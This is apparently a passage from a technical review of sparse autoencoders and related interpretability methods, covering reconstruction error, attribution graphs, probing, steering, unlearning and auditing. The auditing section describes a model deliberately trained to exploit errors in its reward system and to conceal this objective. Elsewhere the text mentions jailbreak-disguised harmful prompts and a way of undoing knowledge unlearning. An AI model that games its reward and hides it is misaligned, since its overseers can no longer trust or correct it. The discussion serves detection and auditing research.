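Their alternative, SASA, learns groups of directions and limits how many groups are active. Using several directions within an active group does not count against sparsity, but a further penalty removes unneeded directions from each group. In Mistral 7B, one group contained the whole ring of months in order. Among the units that responded to month names, the two main groups accounted for 67% of the activity, compared with 28% for the twelve main latents of an ordinary SAE. The comparison somewhat favours SASA, because only 8 groups responded to month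 names, compared with 77 latents, and a group can hold more than a latent. In matched tests on GPT-2, SASA also showed less absorption but reconstructed the activations less well. SASA drops the assumption that features are one-dimensional but keeps linearity, sparsity and the focus on activations.

The "shaping" in *Shaped SAEs* (Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow, 2026) is a linear transformation of the activations before they enter the SAE. One version keeps only the 1,536 of 2,304 dimensions in Gemma-2-2B that most influence the model's output. Each latent still has a single direction, so the method does not help with circles. It responds to Chughtai and Bushnaq's complaint that an SAE may describe parts of the activation the model hardly uses. For images, Tolooshams, Shen and Anandkumar (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability with Sparse Autoencoder Neural Operators*, depart further from the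 ordinary SAE by making each concept's activation a map of where the concept appears in the picture. As a handwritten digit moved across the frame, an ordinary SAE kept switching latents, while theirs kept using the same ones and only the location of their activity changed. They have not tried this on language models.

### How common such features are

Nobody knows how common these features are, and the published examples are a poor guide. They include days, months, years, numbers, colours, ages, temperatures and positions in a line of text. All have a natural order or cycle, and researchers mostly found them by looking for a shape they already had in mind. Bhalla and colleagues call manifolds ubiquitous in language models, but their main evidence comes from concepts they selected for varying continuously. They also show that the model's output changes smoothly as the activation moves from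 one value to the next. This is weaker evidence than the weekday experiments, because a network's output changes smoothly along almost any path.

In the broadest search, Engels and colleagues examined 1,000 groups of latents in GPT-2 and reported three clear examples of multidimensional features. This is some evidence that such features are rare, but it is not decisive, because they could not say why they found so few. They may have failed to interpret some high-scoring groups, most multidimensional features may have more than two dimensions, the grouping method may have missed them, or there may not be many. The later result about cosine similarity makes it more plausible that the grouping method missed them.

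A fair estimate would need a search that doesn't start from a known concept. Bhalla and colleagues tried one that groups latents by whether they activate together. It recovered the curves for temperature, colour and political bias. It also found a curve that nobody had described before, along which Llama arranges scientific text by how uncertain a measurement is.

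## What sparse dictionaries fail to reconstruct

An SAE with enough latents can reconstruct a curve almost perfectly without revealing that it is a curve. Reconstruction error is a separate problem. It is the part of an activation that the SAE does not reproduce, which researchers call dark matter. This is a practical problem if the error shrinks toward zero as dictionaries grow, but if some of it persists and the model uses it, even a complete list of latents would leave out part of the computation.

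### Measuring what is lost

The simplest measure is the fraction of variance unexplained. It divides the SAE's average squared error by the error of always guessing the average activation, so 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than that guess. This weights errors equally in every direction of activation space, though some directions may affect the model's output more than others. In *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026), unexplained variance did not predict which of 15 dictionaries would let researchers control the model's behaviour.

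Another measure looks at what the model does. Researchers replace the activation at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction, let the model run on, and record how much its loss rises. (The loss is high when the model gave little probability to the token that actually came next.) To put the rise on a scale, early SAE papers compared it with the damage from setting the activation to zero:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{model}}}$$

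In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI argued that this scale makes SAEs look better than they are, because zeroing the activation does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction scores well. They trained an SAE with 16 million latents on one late layer of GPT-4, using 40 billion tokens, and it recovered 98.2% of the loss. They proposed measuring instead how much compute it takes to pretrain an ordinary language model to the same loss. By that measure, GPT-4 with the SAE inserted matched a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

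The same reconstruction error can look small when measured by loss and large when measured by compute. Suppose a model's loss is 2, and zeroing the activation raises it to 12. An SAE that recovers 98.2% of that increase leaves the loss at 2.18, or 9% too high. Suppose also that loss is proportional to compute to the power −0.05, so that ten times the compute lowers it by only about 11%. A model trained with a share $s$ of the original compute then has a loss of $2s^{-0.05}$, which equals 2.18 when $s$ is about 0.18. Using the SAE's reconstruction therefore raises the loss as much as cutting the training compute to about 18% would.

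The compute figure is arguably closer to what people care about. Most of GPT-4's compute went into the last small improvements in loss, and the abilities that researchers most want to explain may depend on them. But two models with equal loss can have different weaknesses. An SAE might make every prediction slightly worse, while a smaller model might lack particular skills, and the compute figure does not reflect this difference. It also measures the effect of replacing only one layer. Researchers can use the same measure for other methods that replace part of a model, including those that decompose weights.

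### A floor under the error

An SAE's error falls predictably as its dictionary grows, but Gao and colleagues fitted the trend much better when they added a term that does not depend on the dictionary's size. For GPT-4, with $n$ latents of which $k$ are active at a time, their formula for the unexplained share is

$$e^{-0.50 + 0.26\ln k - 0.017\ln n - 0.042\ln k\,\ln n} + e^{-1.32 - 0.085\ln k}$$

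The first term shrinks toward zero as $n$ grows, while the second is constant. With 128 active latents, the formula predicts an error of 28% for a million latents, 23% for 16 million and 18% for an unlimited number, so most of what the largest SAEs missed would remain at any size. Allowing more active latents lowers this limit only slowly, from 20% with 32 to 18% with 128.

This floor is an extrapolation, since nobody has trained an SAE large enough to reach it. Gao and colleagues had not expected a floor, and suggested that activations might contain some other kind of structure or, in the extreme case, plain noise. As Shi and colleagues point out, this left the floor's origin unresolved.

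### The predictable part of the error

Two of the researchers who found the weekday circles went on to study the leftover itself. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, examined published SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. For each SAE, they looked for the matrix $B$ that best predicts the error from the original activation:

$$a - \hat a = Ba + r$$

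The linear error $Ba$ is the part of the error that the matrix $B$ can predict, and the nonlinear error $r$ is the rest. $B$ was fitted on 150,000 activations and tested on 97,000 others.

Suppose the SAE has no latent for some feature, and the feature's direction is perpendicular to all the others. The error then contains that feature whenever it is present, and a linear map can compute that part of the error exactly from the activation. The SAE's encoder can also make errors that no linear map can reproduce. For example, if a latent is zero when its feature's strength is below 0.3 and correct above that, the error rises to 0.3 and then drops to zero as the strength increases.

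The matrices predicted between 15% and 72% of the variation in the error vector, depending on the SAE, and about half in a typical case. A linear probe on the activation predicted the error's squared length better, explaining 70% to 95% of its variation. The SAEs tend to produce reconstructions about 10% too short, but this does not explain why the matrices could predict the error vector. If it did, the predicted error would point the same way as the activation, but their cosine similarity was only about 0.5.

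As SAEs with the same sparsity grew wider, the linear error shrank. In the middle layers, the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant, both on individual tokens and on average. In other layers it fell somewhat, though Engels and colleagues had too few SAEs there to be sure. They infer that the linear error contains many features that larger SAEs learn, while the nonlinear error mostly does not, so scaling may not be the only or the best way to explain more of a model.

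They ran several tests of whether the two parts really differ. One test uses a property of perpendicular features. Suppose two such features are each either off or on, with lengths 2 and 3 when on. The dot product of an activation with the sum of both full-strength features is 4, 9 or 13 when at least one is on, which is exactly the activation's squared length. If an error consists of missing features, its squared length should therefore be easy to predict linearly. The linear error's squared length was clearly easier to predict this way than the nonlinear error's. They also trained a new SAE on each part. The SAE trained on the nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear error, and its latents scored about five percentage points lower for interpretability. These two differences point the same way but are small.

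Leaving out the nonlinear part of the error makes the model's predictions worse. When Engels and colleagues added either that part or the rest of the error back to the reconstruction, the predictions improved roughly in proportion to the size of the part added.

### What the leftover could be

Rare features probably account for a good share of the linear error, since that is the part that shrinks as dictionaries grow. This reading is the most favourable to the framing, because the missing features would be of the expected kind and a larger SAE would find them. But the reconstruction error is a poor guide to how many features an SAE has missed. According to *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026), an optimal SAE can leave a feature out if the feature varies widely while each latent is inactive. A feature such as "labrador" fails this condition because it never occurs without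 "dog". An SAE with a latent for "dog" has to mix the labrador direction into that latent, so the missing feature distorts the latent instead of showing up in the error.

Dense structure, present on most tokens and spread over many dimensions, would explain an error floor more naturally. An SAE that may use only a few dozen latents at a time cannot represent this structure, however large its dictionary. Engels and colleagues see signs of such structure in their extrapolation, where the total error levels off above the nonlinear error, so some linearly predictable error would remain even in enormous SAEs. They suggest giving SAEs a small dense channel alongside the sparse latents. Curved features are a weaker explanation, since Shi and colleagues note that curvature alone does not establish a lasting error.

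Engels and colleagues think the nonlinear error consists mostly of mistakes that the SAE itself introduces. To check their method, they used an SAE's reconstructions as stand-in activations, because they knew exactly which latents had produced them. They added noise to these activations to simulate the dense part, and to the SAE's output to simulate its own mistakes. Their estimates of the two correlated with the added noise at 0.98 and 0.90. But when they built the stand-ins from random directions, the method gave misleading results even without noise. The diagnosis therefore depends on real features being arranged much like SAE latents, which is one of the points in dispute. A slower procedure for choosing which latents to activate cut the total error by 3 to 5% but hardly changed the nonlinear error, so a weak encoder is probably not the main cause.

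The leftover tests sparsity more directly than it tests the framing's other assumptions. A persistent dense part would mean that a few active features never add up to the whole activation. An SAE with an imperfect encoder would produce some nonlinear error even if every feature were a direction, so that error doesn't show that linearity is false. Engels and colleagues found that the squared length of the whole activation is almost perfectly predictable, and took this as reassuring for the idea of many one-dimensional features. But a circular feature can pass the same test. If its points all lie equally far from the origin and have the same component along a direction that signals "some weekday", a probe along that direction predicts their length exactly. The leftover also can't show that activations are the right thing to decompose, or that the units are unique, since different dictionaries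 can leave the same error.

### Error nodes in attribution graphs

Missing structure does more damage in a circuit, because a gap at one step hides everything that led up to it. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) built attribution graphs with a cross-layer transcoder, whose latents read the residual stream at one layer and contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. When they replaced every MLP block of an 18-layer model with this transcoder, the model's top next-token prediction stayed the same on 50% of test prompts. They chose prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence. The transcoder's error averaged 11.5% for this model, and a transcoder with 30 million latents averaged 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

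To study one prompt, the team adds back whatever the transcoder missed, so that the outputs match the original model's exactly. Each correction appears in the graph as an error node. An error node has arrows leading out but none leading in, and nobody can say what it means.

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of a graph avoids error nodes. The completeness score is the share of the input to important nodes that comes from latents or prompt tokens. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that starts from the prompt rather than from error nodes. In graphs they offer as representative, a cross-layer transcoder scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement, while per-layer transcoders scored 0.78 and 0.37. The replacement score differs more because losses to error nodes compound along a path. If each step gets 80% of its input from latents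 or tokens, a path of two steps keeps 64% and a path of four keeps 41%. Cross-layer transcoders help largely by shortening the paths, which in one example averaged 2.3 steps instead of 3.7.

In one case, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a malware request written in scrambled spelling, but researchers could not trace why because nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes.

Neither score counts everything that is missing. The graphs take the attention patterns from the original model as given, so they show what information moved between tokens but not why. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", the graph shows that the model predicts "Sally" because the name appeared earlier. It omits the interesting step, in which an attention head finds the word that followed "Aunt" last time. The scores also don't measure whether the labels are right. Ameisen and colleagues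 made many mistakes when they labelled latents for addition from text examples, and found them only because they could check all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100.

Error nodes can contain specific information. *what is the functional role of sae errors*, a post from an AI Safety Camp project, examined circuits that choose the verb form after phrases such as "The girls that the assistants hate". These circuits came from an earlier SAE-based method. Removing the error nodes in the residual stream did far more damage than removing the ones in the attention and MLP blocks. Replacing error nodes with those from a sentence that needed the other verb form also pushed the model toward that form, which would be surprising if they were only noise. The project did not test whether the linear or the nonlinear error was responsible.

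### What the graphs revealed

Despite these gaps, the attribution graphs are the most detailed results the framing has produced. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used them to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated latents for Texas and then latents that promote "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas latents and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The graph also contained a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the two-step reasoning coexists with a shortcut.

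The finding that the model plans some rhymes in advance was less expected, because the team had assumed it would improvise them at the end of the line. In one example, the model had to follow a line ending in "grab it" with one that rhymed. Latents for "rabbit" and "habit" were active on the line break, before the model began the second line. Suppressing "rabbit" led the model to write a different line that ended naturally in "habit". In another test, steering toward a different last word worked only at the line break. The team found latents for planned words in only about half the poems they examined, either because the model does not always plan or because the transcoder missed them.

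Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful cases capture only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. That is a good success rate for a tool meant to suggest hypotheses, especially since an experienced user could often understand a graph within an hour or two, but it makes the graphs a poor basis for ruling anything out. Lindsey and colleagues wrote that their method would quite likely miss computation that matters for safety, and called it a "stepping stone" they expected to replace. Other researchers can now make such graphs with the open library *Circuit-Tracer* (2025), which its developers tested on models of up to 14 billion parameters.

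### Latents near the cutoff

An attribution graph describes what a model computes on one prompt, but researchers also use it to predict what would happen if they changed a latent. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, showed that these predictions can fail because a TopK SAE activates only the latents with the highest scores, so a small change can swap one latent for another. Suppose the SAE keeps two latents, and the top three scores are 5.0, 3.0 and 2.9. If an intervention at the previous layer raises the third score to 3.1, that latent's activation jumps from 0 to 3.1, and the activation of the latent at 3.0 drops to 0. The attribution graph keeps the original selection, so it predicts no change.

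Li tested this on SAEs for three small Pythia models. Setting one latent to zero changed which latents were active at the next layer in 74 to 89% of cases. In one pair of SAEs, the standard prediction of how the next layer's latents change had a median relative error of 0.739, where predicting no change would give an error of 1. Li then added the predicted changes to all the latents' scores and selected the top latents again, which cut the error to 0.121.

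Yet predicting the latents better made predictions of the model's behavior worse. On a verb agreement task, the average error rose from 0.146 logits to 0.285, more than the 0.237 from predicting no change. The cause is the dark matter, the SAE's reconstruction error. When one latent replaces another near the cutoff, the reconstruction changes sharply although the activation barely changes, and the SAE's error changes to offset the difference. Li's test had kept the old error. Researchers often do the same when they edit a latent because, as Lamsiyah and colleagues explain, dropping the error would mix the effect of the edit with damage from poor reconstruction. But at later layers, the old error may no longer fit the new latents. A graph whose error nodes have no inputs omits this dependence.

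The cutoff also explains some of the disagreement between training runs. Li expressed the graph from one random seed in terms of another seed's latents and reconstructed 85% of it. The figure fell to 47% when the second graph kept only its active latents, and most of the loss came from latents just below the cutoff. Some of the apparent difference in units therefore comes from which latents near the cutoff each run keeps.

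We don't know how far this applies to the graphs of Claude. The effect was small in the one pair of ReLU SAEs that Li tested, where the standard prediction had an error of 0.075. Anthropic's transcoders use JumpReLU, so their latents also jump when they cross a threshold, but these latents don't compete for a fixed number of places. The Texas and rabbit results are better supported than the graphs that suggested them, because Lindsey and colleagues confirmed the results by changing the original model and observing what it wrote.

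## Sparse autoencoders against simpler methods on practical tasks

An SAE might still be useful even if it splits curves, merges concepts and leaves part of every activation unexplained. From 2024, several groups tested this by comparing SAEs with simpler methods on tasks defined without reference to interpretability, such as recognising harmful requests. The simpler methods usually did better. Many of the researchers had worked on SAEs, so they had little reason to want this result. But the studies are not fully independent, since Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, for example, worked on two of the largest.

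### Detecting harmful intent

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported trying to detect harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B, a chat model. A prompt counted as harmful if the user asked for something that would do or enable harm, whether or not the model refused. The team chose this task because they thought SAEs might have an advantage. A dense linear probe can put weight on every dimension of the raw activation, so it can fit accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples. A probe limited to a few SAE latents is less able to do this, and if those latents match the concepts the model uses, it should work better on unfamiliar prompts.

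The team used 4,046 prompts for training, 1,014 for validation and 3,850 for an out-of-distribution test. They disguised some harmful requests with jailbreaks (wordings meant to get past a model's refusals) and put some harmful-looking text inside innocent tasks, such as counting its words. The out-of-distribution test drew on different sources and used jailbreaks and innocent tasks that did not appear in training.

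The dense linear probe had an AUROC (the probability that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one) of 1.0 on the training and validation prompts and 0.999 on the out-of-distribution prompts. No single latent could fit even the training set. Probes on about 20 latents fitted it and worked on new prompts of the same kind, but they generalised distinctly worse than the dense probe to the out-of-distribution prompts. The team had predicted the opposite. The SAEs had been trained on data without conversations, so the team fine-tuned them on chat data, but this closed only about half the gap.

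They also trained a dense probe on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the activation. It scored only 0.001 lower on the training prompts but 0.048 lower on the out-of-distribution ones. The reconstruction had therefore lost information about harmful intent that mattered mainly on unfamiliar prompts.

Because the dense probe was nearly perfect, an SAE could at best tie with it. The SAEs had also improved the dense probe's score by exposing flaws in the data. In an early version, one of the best latents for separating harmful from harmless prompts seemed to detect question marks, because only the harmless examples included questions. The team removed this and similar cues before the comparison. Otherwise the dense probe would presumably have learned them and generalised less well.

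Smith and colleagues considered several explanations for the SAEs' poor performance. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would fail this test. The SAE may lack some relevant latents or have learned distorted versions of them. Finally, the latents for accidental cues may be as clean as those for genuine ones, so a sparse probe would not favor the genuine ones. The team guessed that several of these explanations were true. They cited this result and similar ones from other groups when they made SAE research a lower priority.

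The comparison was fair for anyone who wants to block harmful requests, because they need a detector for harm as people define it. One reader objected that it was unfair because the model's own concept of harm may differ slightly from the one the labels define. A linear probe finds whatever direction fits the labels best, whereas a good SAE should return the model's concept. The reader suggested testing how well SAEs predict the model's behaviour instead, for example whether it will refuse. That would be a better test of whether SAEs find the model's own units.

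### Classification on 113 datasets

A single task might happen to suit probes, so Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 datasets for *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. Each dataset labels texts with the answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether a headline made the front page. Their SAE probes used the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes. The baselines were five standard classifiers on the raw activations, including logistic regression, which is a linear probe.

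A researcher who tries enough SAEs will find one that outperforms other methods by luck. To guard against this, the team simulated a practitioner who picks the method with the best validation score, and checked whether adding SAE probes to the options improved results on test data. With plenty of balanced training data, the practitioner chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance was slightly lower than without SAE probes.

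The team had expected SAEs to do better under harder conditions. They reduced the training data to as few as two examples, cut one class to as little as 5% of the examples, and flipped up to half of the labels at random. SAE probes gave no meaningful improvement on average in any of these cases. On eight datasets whose test examples differed systematically from the training examples, SAE probes often generalised worse than logistic regression. One latent identified English sentences containing "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99, but this fell to 0.64 when the team translated the sentences into French, because the latent is not active on the French phrase. Its automatic label described mentions of living rooms and did not indicate that it would miss the French phrase.

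An earlier Anthropic study by Bricken and colleagues had reported a slight advantage for SAE probes on one biology-related dataset. Kantamneni and colleagues suggested that the choice of baseline may explain this result. Bricken and colleagues used each latent's highest activation across the prompt for the SAE probe, and the highest value of each activation coordinate for the baseline. Taking the maximum suits latents, which may each have a meaning, but not the residual stream's coordinates, which are arbitrary. When Kantamneni and colleagues pooled latents across the prompt and compared them with ordinary probes on the last token, SAEs won on 19.6% of datasets, up from 2.2%. That share fell to 8.7% when they added a baseline that learns which tokens to attend to.

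They also compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer designs did slightly better on average, but the trend was not statistically significant.

### Steering toward a concept

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared methods for detecting a concept and for steering a model toward it. They used two Gemma models and, for each layer they studied, 500 concepts from the published labels of the SAE's own latents. A language model wrote 144 training examples per concept, half with the concept and half without. One of the simplest methods subtracts the average activation of the second group from that of the first:

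$$w = \bar a_{\text{with}} - \bar a_{\text{without}}$$

Researchers detect the concept by measuring how far an activation extends along this difference-in-means direction, $w$, and steer the model by adding a multiple of $w$. Another language model gave each steered response three ratings from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, answering the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a response rated 0 on any of them scores 0 overall.

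| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |
| SAE latent with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

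Poor labels explain most of the SAEs' weakness at detection. When Wu and colleagues used the training examples to choose the best latent, the gap between SAEs and difference in means shrank by about 90%. But a classifier that only counted words did about as well as that latent, which means many of these concepts must have been easy to detect.

The linear probe was among the best methods for detection and among the worst for steering. To see how this can happen, suppose the activation is $(c+n,\ n)$, where $c$ is a concept that is either 0 or 1 and $n is unrelated random noise. The best detector subtracts the second coordinate from the first to cancel the noise, so its direction is (1, −1). But when the concept appears, the activation moves along (1, 0), the difference in means. Steering along the probe's direction would also shift the second coordinate, which doesn't depend on the concept.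 The best direction for reading a concept can therefore differ from the direction in which the network writes it, and the slogan that features are directions doesn't distinguish the two. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, rely on the same distinction when they take an SAE's decoder directions, not its encoder's, as the learned features.

Several groups replied that *AxBench* had used the wrong latents. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) separated latents that respond to something in the input from latents that change the output, and found that few do both. When they strengthened a latent that detects the word "primary", the model eventually repeated "school" over and over. Strengthening a latent that promotes words for hair produced a fluent sentence about a girl's messy hair. To find latents that change the output without using labelled data,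 they strengthened each latent once on a neutral prompt and measured how much more likely its associated words became.

On Gemma 2 9B, the latents that passed this filter scored 0.546 and 0.470 at the two layers tested. SAEs in *AxBench* scored 0.191 and 0.140, while LoRA scored about 0.6 and prompting 1.07. Some of the gain over the *AxBench* SAEs came from other differences in the set-up, since Arad and colleagues got 0.293 and 0.387 before filtering. The filter also drops concepts whose latents steer badly, whereas the other methods' scores cover all the concepts.

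Jørgensen and Hansen relabelled latents by matching them to user tags on Stack Exchange posts. When they used the best matches and chose a steering strength for each latent, SAEs came close to LoRA but stayed below prompting. They call this a partial rebuttal. They think prompting is an almost unbeatable baseline because developers train chat models to follow prompts, and they describe steering with latents as "controlled damage". *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that picking the latents most correlated with a behaviour is not the best way to steer it, and that latents pointing in nearly the same direction as a linear probe steer about equally well.

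These replies show that some SAE latents are good steering directions. But SAEs were originally attractive for steering because a researcher could look up a concept in a ready-made dictionary and amplify it, and the replies don't restore that advantage.

### Steering toward a language

Gurgurov and colleagues compared ways of making Llama 3.1 8B answer in a chosen language. Their benchmark, *CLaS-Bench* (2026), contains 70 questions in each of 32 languages and scores answers on both relevance and use of the target language. Difference in means scored 84.5 out of 100, and a method that adjusts language-specific neurons scored 80.1. The better of two prompts scored 67.7, partly because the model often failed to switch to English when the question was in another language. Linear probe directions scored 48.6, and difference in means applied to SAE latents scored 42.3.

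The two difference-in-means results came from different layers, 20 for the activations and 25 for the SAE. Lamsiyah and colleagues warn that the gap cannot be attributed to the SAE alone, because of this and other differences in how the settings were selected. Published SAEs were available for only five layers of this model, including layer 20. The SAE did no better there than at layer 25, so using layer 20 for both methods would not have narrowed the gap.

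Some algebra shows what else separates the two methods. Let $\bar a$, $\bar z$ and $\bar e$ be the average activation, latents and reconstruction error for a language, with $t$ for the target language and $s$ for the source. Since an activation is the reconstruction $Dz + d$ plus the error,

$$D(\bar z_t - \bar z_s) = (\bar a_t - \bar a_s) - (\bar e_t - \bar e_s)$$

The left-hand side is the SAE's steering direction. It equals the ordinary difference in means minus the part of the difference between the languages that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Apart from layer and steering strength, the two methods differ only in this dark matter. Gurgurov and colleagues suggest reconstruction error and poor coverage of some languages in the SAE's training data as possible explanations for the gap. The comparison is weak evidence about whether individual latents are good units, because the method adds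 up all the latents that differ between the languages.

### Removing hazardous knowledge

In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tried to stop two small Gemma models from answering multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. To exclude lucky guesses, they tested only questions that a model answered correctly in all 24 orders of the four options. They chose latents that were often active on hazardous texts but rarely on Wikipedia, and clamped them to a fixed negative value whenever they became active. Setting the latents to zero was ineffective, so the models could evidently reach the answers without them.

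The baseline was RMU, a method that fine-tunes the weights to disrupt activations on hazardous text. The SAE method removed a similar amount of knowledge. It did more damage to answers on unrelated subjects but raised the loss on ordinary web text less. As a control, Farrell and colleagues kept each latent as the trigger but pushed the activation along the direction of another latent chosen at random. This worked much less well in one model but just as well in the other. The second result suggests that the original latents in that model had only served to detect the topic, and that a large push in almost any direction would have disrupted the answer.

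In *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025) reduced the side effects by clamping latents only when a whole prompt appeared to be about the hazardous topic. Their method measures the share of tokens on which any of the chosen latents is active, and clamps those latents if the share exceeds a threshold that 95% of ordinary texts stay below. The model then correctly answered 29.64% of the hazardous questions whose answers it had reliably known, close to the 25% expected from guessing. It answered 50.00% correctly after RMU and 59.22% after Farrell and colleagues' method. All three methods preserved about 99% of its accuracy on unrelated subjects. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) also reports that conditional clamping retains safe knowledge better than the earlier methods.

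This reverses the earlier result, but much of the improvement came from better decisions about when to intervene. Deciding when to intervene is a detection task, and linear probes usually beat SAEs at detection. Muhamed and colleagues did not include a version triggered by a probe among the baselines in their main comparison. Kantamneni and colleagues mention another success at suppressing a known concept, in which Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs beat the baselines at stopping a model from writing regular expressions (a notation for search patterns) when labelled data were scarce. Smith and colleagues consider such cases somewhat niche, because the concept is simple and an SAE can easily learn it.

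### The baselines assume linearity too

These results count against sparse dictionaries much more than against linear representation, so they don't defeat the features-and-circuits framing as a whole. A linear probe and a difference-in-means direction each represent a concept as one direction in activation space, so both rely on linearity when they beat SAEs. Gurgurov and colleagues concluded from their results that models encode the output language in a linearly accessible form. Kantamneni and colleagues included nonlinear classifiers among their baselines, but logistic regression alone beat the SAE probes on average in every condition.

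A direction can exist in a model's activations even if no single SAE latent represents it. In the earlier example, the SAE learns one latent for each combination of colour and shape, so no latent represents "red". A linear probe can still find the direction for red, and a sparse probe can rebuild it from the three latents for red shapes. Harmful intent could be a similar case, since single latents failed to detect it and groups of latents did much better. These tasks do not show whether such a failure comes from the sparsity penalty, the lack of a unique set of units, or latents that the SAE never learned.

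Prompting and fine-tuning do not represent a concept as a direction, so their lead in steering is not evidence for or against linearity. RMU is an intermediate case. It changes the weights, but Farrell and colleagues cite a finding by Arditi and Chughtai that removing a single direction from the model's activations restores a significant part of the knowledge RMU seemed to delete.

These results also don't support the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis. Researchers can train probes only for concepts they have already labelled, so successful probes don't show what else the model represents or how. A probe for Tuesday, for example, works even though the model represents the days of the week as points on a circle. Successful steering doesn't show which unit of analysis is right either. In *CLaS-Bench*, individual neurons came within five points of the best method, though the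 field had largely given up on them as units of analysis.

### Looking for concepts nobody has named

In probing and steering, the researcher starts with a concept and looks for it in the model. Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, argue that the negative results all come from tasks of this kind, and that SAEs are better suited to finding concepts the researcher doesn't know in advance. For example, someone auditing a model for fairness could search its SAE latents for unexpected concepts that bias its output, and a medical researcher could search for unexpected predictors of a health outcome. Smith and colleagues also list generating hypotheses about labelled texts among the more promising uses. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) similarly says of models with hidden objectives that a linear probe can help classify whether a model has a misaligned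 objective, but can't reveal what the objective is.

The question-mark latent at DeepMind is a small example of such a discovery, and Kantamneni and colleagues found two more. In a dataset meant to separate human writing from ChatGPT's, one of the best latents responded mainly to full stops, which worked because the ChatGPT texts more often ended with one. In a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, a latent for ungrammatical text often conflicted with the labels, and the labels were often wrong. When the team had three language models vote on 1,000 of the sentences, the vote differed from 25% of the labels. On those sentences, the latent matched the vote considerably more often than a logistic regression trained on the original labels did.

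But Kantamneni and colleagues then found the same problems without an SAE. Logistic regression also flagged many of the mislabelled sentences. They found the full stops by running the logistic regression classifier over 2.8 million tokens of ordinary text and looking at where its output was highest. SAEs are therefore not necessary for checking data, but they are convenient because their latents already have automatic labels, and a set of latents can reveal several separate cues where a single probe shows only the most important one.

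Auditing games are a more ambitious test of discovery. One team trains a model to have a hidden flaw, and others try to find it. Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit errors in its reward system and to conceal this objective. According to *AuditBench* (2026), three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) notes that the auditing tools included behavioural tests and analysis of the model's data as well as SAEs. The teams' success alone therefore doesn't show how much SAEs contributed. Measuring a tool's contribution requires comparing auditors who have it with auditors who don't, and *Would this change your answer?* (2026) evaluates interpretability tools this way. It also cautions that auditing games usually rely on flaws implanted by narrow fine-tuning, and that a tool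 that finds these may not help with flaws that arise naturally.

In the comments on DeepMind's post, people who value SAEs disagreed about what SAEs are for. One commenter compared them to clustering algorithms, which give a quick first impression of unfamiliar data but often draw boundaries in unhelpful places. The commenter thought researchers should use an SAE to form a hypothesis and then switch to a supervised method, but was unsure whether SAEs generate better hypotheses than methods that only examine a model's inputs and outputs, which need no expensive training beforehand.

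Another commenter conceded that SAEs had disappointed anyone who hoped for a complete and accurate list of a model's features, but had never thought such a list necessary. This commenter attributed only about 35% of the expected value of interpretability to discovering unanticipated problems, and most of the rest to correcting a known problem without data that isolate it. The commenter's example came from *Sparse Feature Circuits*, a method they had helped develop. A classifier trained to predict people's professions from their biographies uses gender as a cue because gender and profession coincide in the training data. A linear probe for gender would need examples in which they don't coincide. With an SAE, a researcher can read the labels of the latents the classifier relies on and switch off those that concern gender.

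The commenter acknowledged that deleting some tokens from the text also works well on this task, which makes it a weaker demonstration than it first appeared. Someone else doubted that the situation would arise often in practice, because anyone willing to put that much effort into interpretability could put it into collecting the missing data.

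## Parameter decomposition: explaining weights instead of activations

Parameter decomposition looks for structure in a network's weights, whereas SAEs, transcoders and linear probes look for it in the activations. Christensen and Riggs (2025) argue in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* that training writes mechanisms into the weights, which would make them a natural place to search. Goodfire, an interpretability company working on the approach, adds that knowing a model has a feature for Paris doesn't explain how the model builds that feature or what it computes from it. On this view, mechanisms are more basic than features. Lee Sharkey, who helped develop the three main parameter decomposition methods, sees the approach as a possible third wave of mechanistic interpretability.

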